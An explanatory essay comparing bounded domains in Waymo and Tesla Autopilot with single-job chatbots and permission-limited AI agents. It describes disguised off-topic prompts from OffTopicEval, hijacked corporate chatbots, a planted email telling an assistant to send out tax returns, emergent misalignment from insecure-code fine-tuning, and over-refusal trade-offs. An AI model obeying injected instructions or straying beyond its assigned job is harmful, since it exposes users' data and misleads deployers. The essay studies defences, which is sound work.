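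The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

Waymo's own researchers have published intervals for a slightly older dataset, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human benchmark for time as well as place. They found 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

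The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. If we treat the human rate as exact, a count of 64 implies a reduction of between 60% and 76%.

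This result is lower than Waymo's headline figures mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo did. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did its own analysis but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which no rule requires companies to publish. The other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

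### How much the narrow domain explains

The human drivers in the benchmark used the same kinds of road in the same areas as Waymo's cars and crashed several times as often, so easy roads are unlikely to explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo's cars also drove disproportionately late at night and in dense districts, both of which have higher crash rates. Scanlon and colleagues estimated that people who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties.

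Waymo's restricted operating conditions could still bias the comparison slightly in its favor. The company can suspend service in a bad storm while other people have to drive home, and the benchmark isn't separately adjusted for weather. Snow is unlikely to matter, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

A Waymo differs from an ordinary car in more than its domain. It has more sensors and detailed maps, it does not get drunk or tired, and it can get help from remote staff. The cars are also fairly new, but this seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper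 on insuring such cars, summarises the same results and treats a change of domain as a separate pricing problem.

What happened to Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, is a reason not to give the bounded domain too much credit. Cruise also ran driverless taxis within an approved part of San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, while the other company kept its permission to drive.

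The clearest benefit of confining self-driving cars to set conditions is that their safety is easier to measure. Because Waymo's cars stay in known places, researchers can find out how often human drivers crash there and compare the cars with them fairly. A car that owners could send anywhere would also have to be compared with human drivers on snowy mountain roads and unpaved farm tracks, and few places record how many miles people drive on them.

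### What happened as the domain grew

As the service has expanded, Waymo's crash rates have stayed about as far below those of human drivers as they were before. At the end of 2025, after some 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 83% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. Six months later, the figures were 95%, 82% and 82%. More than a third of the miles in the later total were driven in those six months, so a marked decline in safety would probably have shown up.

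These figures don't cover the whole approved domain. They exclude approved freeway driving, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited for a comparison, and cities where the cars have only just started. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, did not approve the safety plan for the larger California area until August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The tested scope is therefore growing more slowly than the scope regulators allow.

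Evidence about serious injuries accumulates slowly. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate is about 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The evidence is already much stronger for crashes causing any injury, which Waymo's cars had at a rate of 0.81 per million miles, compared with 6.44 for human drivers.

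Waymo says it validates its software in each new area before running driverless cars there. This validation failed to catch a problem in Atlanta and Austin, where investigators documented Waymo cars driving past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. American drivers must generally stop for such buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

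A stopped school bus on a city street is well inside the domain, so confining the cars to that domain did not prevent these errors. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the errors would not appear in the crash statistics either, but a car making the same error could hit a child stepping out from behind the bus.

### Autopilot outside its stated roads

Tesla's Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, so a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no supervision in the conditions they are designed for. Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not stop drivers from using it elsewhere.

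In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot's Autosteer feature for roads like this one, where traffic could cross at junctions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. In 2017 the NTSB, which cannot enforce its recommendations, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

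Tesla did not adopt the restriction, arguing that an operational design domain does not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable roads among the causes, and criticised NHTSA for having no way to check that carmakers had such safeguards.

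Tesla's argument has some merit, since an attentive driver might well benefit from help on an ordinary road. But the NTSB was concerned that the help itself makes drivers less attentive. Restricting the system to highways would not have fully solved the problem either. In 2018, on a freeway within the stated limits in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier, killing a driver who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

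### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened its own investigation of Autopilot in 2021 and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, and accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

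The remedy was a software update. Teslarati, citing the recall's wording, reported that the update added warnings and further checks on the driver, including when someone used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and could eventually suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not stop Autosteer from working on other roads, a restriction the NTSB had recommended six years earlier.

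In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened an inquiry into the remedy, having learned of 20 crashes in updated cars. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one test, NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

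Twenty crashes in about four months do not show that the update failed, because NHTSA did not say how far the cars had driven on Autopilot or how many crashes to expect without the update. The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence. By January 2026 about 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that does not show whether the update works, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

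Waymo restricts its cars to the conditions they were designed for, known as their operational design domain, while Tesla mostly stated Autopilot's limits and relied on drivers to observe them. Waymo's restriction protects passengers equally whether or not they know about it. An Autopilot driver had to know the limit, notice on leaving the highway that it now applied, and switch off a system that still seemed to be working. We cannot tell from the crash records how many lives a stricter limit on Autopilot would have saved, because the two systems differ in many other ways, including who is supposed to watch the road.

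### Whether drivers know the limits

Many regular users of driver-assistance systems treat them as more capable than they are. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems. In the survey, 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

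The Super Cruise result suggests that enforcing limits on where a system works may not correct people's beliefs about what it can do. Super Cruise works only on highways that General Motors has mapped, a much stricter limit than Autopilot had, yet its users were at least as likely as Autopilot's to overestimate their system. They may have learned where the system works without learning that they still had to supervise it there. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song.

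IIHS suggested that names and marketing contributed to the differences, since "Autopilot" recalls an aircraft and "Assist" sounds like help. That is plausible, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the design or of who buys each car. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men. The gap between 53% and 42% is barely larger than chance would explain in samples of this size, though both figures are far above 12%.

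Drivers did not seem to resent enforcement. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had switched off and would not restart, although some of them may have been describing a brief pause. A slim majority of those who had been locked out found it irritating. But after hearing what lockouts were for, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

People can also adapt to a system's limits without being able to describe them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles. Some systems keep helping when the driver steers a little within the lane, and others stop. Owners tended to believe that theirs kept helping, whether or not it did. Yet when shown a video of a car passing a trailer that was weaving in and out of its lane, owners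 whose systems did keep helping were 48% less likely than other owners to expect to go past it hands-free.

Driving the car had apparently given the owners habits that did not match their own account of how it worked. If so, changing what a system permits may do more for safety than rewriting the manual. However, these findings rest on what people said they would do after watching a video, and cautious drivers may have chosen different cars in the first place.

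### Public trust in driverless cars

National polls in the United States follow the safety record only loosely. In an annual survey of drivers by the motoring organisation AAA, the share who said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, when Waymo's driverless cars had just completed their first million miles. By early 2025 it had fallen to 61%, and 13% said they would trust such a vehicle, up from 9% a year before. Most respondents had never been in one, and the question does not distinguish a taxi with an approved domain from a private car that its owner can use anywhere. News about an Autopilot crash could easily lower people's trust in Waymo.

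Opinion seems to have moved much further where people see the cars every day. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco that favours robotaxis, found that 67% of the city's voters supported them in July 2025, up from 44% in September 2023. Between those polls, Waymo built up a good safety record in the city, but voters also had time to get used to the cars, and Cruise stopped operating there.

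## General chatbots deployed for a single job

A company that gives a general chatbot a single job can enforce that limit or mostly just state it, the same choice Waymo and Tesla had. Companies usually start by stating the limit in written instructions to the model. How well these instructions work depends on the model and on whether anyone is trying to get around them.

### How a general model becomes a bank assistant

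Suppose a bank wants an assistant that explains how to check a balance or activate a card. It pays for access to a general-purpose model and writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the customer's first message. The prompt typically names the assistant, lists what it should and shouldn't do, and includes a polite sentence for declining other requests.

The bank may add a topic filter, a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads each message and blocks those unrelated to banking. Another filter may check the replies. The bank can also fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it learns the bank's products and tone.

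The steps used to limit a general chatbot to a single job don't reliably remove its other abilities, such as writing Python. The system prompt reaches the model as text, just as the customer's message does. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but a cleverly worded request can still get around it.

A filter is a firmer barrier, but it has to identify correctly what the user is requesting. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, tested whether language models could tell which requests complied with a company's list of policies, and found the problem challenging. One difficulty is that a request can be on topic and still be outside the assistant's job. *DUET* (2026), a paper on training models to obey companies' prohibitions, includes questions about competitors, private information and the thresholds used in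 risk checks. A customer who asks how large a transfer must be to trigger a fraud check is asking about banking, but the bank will not want the assistant to answer.

A chatbot that strays from its job can cause problems even when its answer is correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, a medically correct reply could still breach regulations or professional rules.

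### How OffTopicEval tests the boundary

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well general models keep to an assigned job. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers, travel bookings and human resources, and tested them on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones.

The prompt for the bank assistant, BankHelper, fills about a page. It allows help with balances, card activation and common questions, and forbids transactions, financial advice and unrelated subjects. It includes an instruction to ignore off-topic requests bundled into banking questions, and examples of good replies. The models therefore had clear instructions, probably clearer than those many companies write.

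Each assistant faced three kinds of question:

- **In scope:** GPT-5 wrote 50 questions for each assistant, and three people checked that they belonged to its job.
- **Plainly out of scope:** the researchers took 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, on subjects such as astronomy and anatomy.
- **Disguised:** a language model rewrote the out-of-scope questions to look like part of the assistant's job. A question about planets might become a bank form with the planets as "transaction codes", plus a warning that refusing would spoil a compliance audit.

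The overall score is the harmonic mean 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the share of in-scope questions the assistant accepts and *R* is the average of its two refusal rates. An assistant that answers everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | In scope, accepted | Plainly out of scope, refused | Disguised, refused | Score |
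|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
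| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

Given the same page of instructions, Claude Opus 4.1 kept to its assigned job fairly reliably and the smaller Llama model hardly at all. A customer could not tell which model was behind the name BankHelper. GPT-4o mini refused most disguised questions but also about a third of the legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions more reliably than plain ones, perhaps because the elaborate disguise looked suspicious.

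The disguised questions show what happens when someone tries to fool the assistant, which few bank customers will do, so a refusal rate of 4% does not mean that 96% of everyday off-topic requests would get through. The plain questions are a better guide to ordinary use, and several models did badly on those too. Fooling an assistant once can also make it less likely to refuse later questions. The human resources assistant running on Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plainly out-of-scope questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question.

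### Two fixes and their cost in refused customers

Lei and colleagues tried two fixes that each add an instruction after the customer's message. The first, Q-ground, tells the model to restate the question in its shortest form and then decide whether to answer. Restating the question removes the story about transaction codes. The second, P-ground, tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt before deciding.

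| Model | Legitimate questions wrongly refused: no fix / Q-ground / P-ground | Disguised questions refused: no fix / Q-ground / P-ground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% / 2% / 2% | 63% / 75% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% / 18% / 43% | 37% / 71% / 94% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0% / 9% / 2% | 4% / 37% / 85% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 15% / 11% / 14% | 24% / 73% / 97% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26% / 7% / 63% | 18% / 19% / 69% |

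P-ground worked very well on Llama-3.3 and Qwen-3, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less useful as a bank assistant, raising the share of legitimate questions that the model wrongly refused from about 3.3% to 43.4%. Its effect also varied by language. P-ground improved Mistral in English, but in Hindi it raised the share of legitimate questions that Mistral refused from 33% to 81%.

Longer system prompts involve a similar trade-off. Expanding Mistral's instructions from the first paragraph to all eight raised the share of disguised questions it refused from 7% to 77%, but lowered the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 91% to 72%.

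Extra training did not help. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of questions to answer and questions to refuse. The smaller one, Qwen-3 (4B), then refused 3% of plainly out-of-scope questions, down from 60%. This was a brief attempt with a small dataset, so a bank with more data might do better, but it would have to test whether the training had narrowed the model to its job.

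### Newer models and requests that mix topics

Tests published in 2026 still found large gaps. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 5,920 queries to test seven models against companies' lists of permitted and forbidden content. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of requests designed to get around a prohibition. The queries covered eight industries, so the problem is not limited to banks.

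Customers can also cross a boundary without trying to. Someone with diabetes might ask a food company's assistant what lunches it offers and which one suits their condition. If the company allows product descriptions but forbids personal medical advice, the assistant should describe the lunches without saying which suits the customer. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 900 requests like this, built for 30 invented companies. GPT-5.5 did best but still mishandled 15.9% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 mishandled 49.3%. Five of the models had error rates of only 2% to 4% when tested on the same rules one at a time. On the combined requests, models often handled one part correctly but not the other, for example by withholding the product information along with the medical advice.

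Liu and colleagues chose combinations of rules that were likely to cause trouble, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use. When they had a model write test requests directly from the companies' policies, the error rate was about 4%. But mixed requests, which involve more than one rule, are common. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots and were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. The researchers also sent 90 mixed requests to the live chatbots of three American cities, which mishandled 44 of them.

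Clear instructions can work very well when the user cooperates. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents made no changes outside the task once the request stated the task's limits.

### What happened when single-job chatbots failed

In March 2026 people discovered that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer worked out how Pepper's chat connection functioned and another plugged it into a programming tool, giving coders a free assistant. Chipotle soon changed the product to stop this. According to CX Foundation (2026), users were also getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to stray from its intended job that month.

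Such failures mostly embarrass the company. The University of Sydney (2026) recounts that the parcel firm DPD disabled its chatbot after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the firm. The Information reports that Sierra, which supplied the software for the clothing company Gap's website chatbot, apologised to Gap after someone got the chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. No customer relied on a wrong answer in these cases.

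Mistakes within the job can do more harm. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada never disclosed what technology the chatbot used, so the case may not involve a language model.

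New York City's chatbot for business owners also gave bad advice on its own subject. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the bot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal. The city added disclaimers and appeared to limit the questions the bot would answer, but these changes could not correct the answers it still gave about city rules. A new mayor called the bot "functionally unusable", and the city took it down in February 2026.

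News reports favour funny and shocking failures, so they cannot show which kind is more common. But the Air Canada ruling suggests that a declared job gives people reason to trust what a chatbot says about that job. The tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe the airline's chatbot about its fares, and saw no reason why customers should have to check its answers elsewhere on the site. People have much less reason to rely on a burrito-ordering assistant for help with Python.

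### Taking an ability out of the model

System prompts and filters work only while the company controls the software around the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write a different prompt and leave out the filters. A developer that wants to restrict such a model has to change the model itself.

The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* ("So as not to arm hackers", 2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The lab wanted the model to remain good at ordinary programming.

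Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to hacking skills and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

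A likely reason is that hacking draws on skills Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, find a bug and test a repair already has much of what it needs to exploit the bug. Filtering should work better on abilities that depend on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. These models knew much less about the subject, performed normally on unrelated tasks, and did not easily regain the knowledge when the researchers later trained them on it. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

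A bank could not make a single-job assistant by removing nearly everything except banking from what a model learns, because the model learns how to understand customers from the rest.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

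*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment that the controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational, did not show this effect. So neither fine-tuning nor insecure code is enough to explain the result. It seems to matter that the examples show an assistant quietly harming the person it is supposed to help.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later reported that such training strengthened a pattern inside the model associated with toxic characters, and that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the damage. This fits the idea that the model learns to play a bad character as well as to write bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are compatible, though erosion alone does not explain why the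 educational examples were harmless. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal state before the narrow training helped predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards, and that the training shifted that state in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated questions.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3 (70B) on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. A bank might use similar data by accident if it fine-tuned its assistant on old sales conversations without noticing how many of them pushed unsuitable loans. Testing the assistant only on banking questions could then miss the damage, so even a single-job assistant needs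 some tests outside its job.

### Building narrow systems instead

Some researchers would rather avoid open-ended systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people mostly want particular services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Each has a defined result and can run with limited time and resources. Developing AI also consists of such tasks, so AI services could help build better services. Together they could eventually do whatever a general superintelligence could, without any single system needing broad, long-term goals. People could test each service separately and use one to check another's work.

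A "tool AI" is limited in what it can do rather than in the subjects it covers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A chatbot that discusses any subject but cannot act on its answers would be a tool in this sense, though its subject would not be narrow like the bank assistant's.

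Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will pay for systems that act on their own, because waiting for a human to approve each step is slow. He also argued that agents can become more capable than tools, since they can choose what to look up, try or compute next. The spread of coding agents supports his prediction about demand. It shows that buyers may not accept slower or less capable systems for the sake of safety, but it doesn't show that tools are less safe.

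General models have sometimes been better even at specialised work. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. GPT-4, which had no such specialisation, soon beat it on several financial tests, and general models later beat clinical products on written medical questions. In OffTopicEval, the models that kept to their assigned jobs best were also large general ones. A chatbot needs some knowledge beyond banking to recognise that a form full of planets is not really a banking question.

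A company can use a general model's knowledge without letting the model write its own answers. A bank could have the model read each question and choose from 200 answers that its staff had written and checked. The model might still choose the wrong answer, but it could not invent a refund policy or write Python code. A customer whose question fitted none of the 200 answers would have to wait for a member of staff.

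## Limiting an agent's tools and permissions

Limits on what a system can do, such as the bank's 200 prepared answers, matter even more for agents, which send emails, move files and run programs. An agent can act only through its software tools and the access that comes with them, and engineers can restrict both without changing the model.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, is about half a century old. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a note about an early shared computer system, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles for secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is still standard teaching, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a university lecture on computer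 security, reproduces the 1975 list.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for the rule. A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong. And if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

They also wanted programs to start with no access and gain it only by explicit permission. If an engineer forgets to grant something, the program fails and somebody soon complains. If the engineer grants full access by default and forgets to forbid something, the gap can go unnoticed for years, because people doing ordinary work don't run into it. Two more of their principles apply directly to agents. A system should check every access, including repeated ones, and where feasible it should require two separate keys, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.

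In 1975 a programmer could often list in advance what a program would need, because the code fixed its steps. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based partly on text that strangers wrote. That text may contain instructions that the model wrongly follows, a problem known as prompt injection. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. Anyone who lets an agent read their email faces much the same problem.

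### Where an agent can be confined

The most basic way to limit an agent is to restrict which tools it has. An agent with no tool for deleting messages cannot delete one, whatever the model writes. But the tools have to be specific. A tool that runs any command on a computer can do almost everything other tools can, so an agent that has it is barely limited.

Developers can also restrict the arguments a tool accepts, which are the details the model fills in, such as an email's recipient or the amount of a payment. A payment tool might reject payments above £50 or to anyone the customer has not paid before. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so a message that fools the model does not change them.

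Rules about where data may go are harder to enforce. A company might let an agent read staff sick notes to plan cover for absences, and also let it email customers, but not want anything from the notes to end up in an email. The software has to track where each piece of text came from, even after the model has summarised it or mixed it with other text.

The agent's credentials, which prove to other services that it may use them, also limit what it can do. An agent that borrows its user's login can do everything the user can, for as long as the login lasts. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes and a permission ceiling that holds even if someone rewrites the agent's own permissions. Without that ceiling, an agent that can edit access rules could give itself more access.

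Finally, an action can require a person's approval. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft recommends this for high-impact actions such as deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. Approval is a version of the second key, but people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading the requests. Stricter limits elsewhere can reduce how many requests they see. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to set files and network connections cut approval requests by 84% in internal use. That figure does not show whether users understand what they are approving.

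Written instructions to the model do not count as one of these limits, because they work only if the model obeys them. Microsoft lists relying on prompts, or on assurances that "the agent will only do X", as a common mistake.

### An email assistant with fewer and fewer permissions

Suppose Nadia, a self-employed accountant, has an AI assistant that can read her inbox, change her calendar, open web pages and send email. She asks it to find a time to meet a client next week and to email him. Her inbox also contains a message in which a stranger tells any AI system that reads it to send recent tax returns to an outside address. If the assistant treats this as an instruction to follow, its permissions won't prevent it from sending the returns.

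Nadia could narrow those permissions one at a time, keeping each earlier change unless a later one replaces it.

| Change to the permissions | Harm removed | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes drafts but cannot send them | It emails tax returns to the stranger | Tax returns leave through a web request or a calendar invitation |
| It cannot open web pages | Data leave through a web request | It invites the stranger to a meeting and puts the data in the invitation |
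| It can read the calendar but not change it | Data leave in an invitation; it deletes appointments | A draft contains another client's figures |
| It can send email again, but only to Tom | None, but strangers still get nothing | Tom receives another client's figures |
| Only free times and Tom's own messages may feed into the reply | Tom receives another client's figures | It offers a bad time or agrees to something Nadia would not |
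| Its access covers only Tom's messages and the calendar, and ends after 15 minutes | It reads the stranger's message; a thief uses its credentials next week | Someone who has taken over Tom's account writes the malicious text |
| Nadia approves the email before it goes | Mistakes she notices | Mistakes she misses |

The second and third rows are easy to overlook. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the page, and the request can carry information, even though the action looks like reading. In 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single incoming email make the assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

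The same year, the programmer Simon Willison suggested, as a rule of thumb, that data theft becomes a serious danger when an agent has private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. Nadia's assistant starts with all three. Removing any one would block the theft, though the assistant might still delete her appointments.

The restrictions also make the assistant less useful. By the end, it cannot look up how long the journey to Tom's office takes or see an email from Tom's colleague saying that he will be on holiday on Thursday. Nadia might accept this for a message to a client but want the assistant to have broader access when she asks for a summary of her week.

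### Prompt injection with and without restrictions

Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated agents in *AgentDojo* (2024). They built 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and combined them with attacks to make 629 security tests. Each attack placed an instruction in material the agent would read. The researchers counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal and how often it still did what the user wanted.

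One defence they tried was a tool filter. Before reading any outside material, the model chose the tools it would need for the user's task, and the software removed the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, their strongest attack succeeded about half the time without a defence and about 7% of the time with the filter. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed around seven in ten tasks with or without the filter.

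A detector for malicious text lowered attack success to about 8%, but the agent then completed only about 41% of its tasks, largely because of false alarms. Repeating the user's request after each tool's output left attack success at about 28%. For this model and these attacks, removing unneeded tools gave the best protection with little downside.

The filter still cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task requires, which was the case in 17% of the security tests. If Nadia asks her assistant to reply to a client, it needs to be able to send email, and an attacker could use that same ability to steal her files. The filter also fails when the agent cannot tell in advance which tools it will need, for example when a user asks it to work through a list of jobs in a document.

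*Progent* (2025), by Tianneng Shi, Jingxuan He and colleagues, deals with part of the 17% by adding rules about the arguments in tool calls. A rule can allow an agent to send email but only to certain addresses, and software checks it before each call. The paper's first version reported that this cut attack success on AgentDojo from about 41% to about 2%, with little loss of completed tasks. The 41% differs from AgentDojo's own figure because the two papers used somewhat different set-ups. Someone has to write the rules. A language model can draft them, but its rules may allow too much.

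*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that also controls the flow of data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, so text in an email cannot add a step to the program. A second model reads the emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information such as a date or an address. The software that runs the program labels each piece with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before every action.

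CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. It also needed nearly three times as much text processing. Whether the guarantee is worth these drawbacks depends on the job. An accountant might readily accept them for an agent that handles client email, while a programmer whose agent reads only her own code would gain little from the guarantee.

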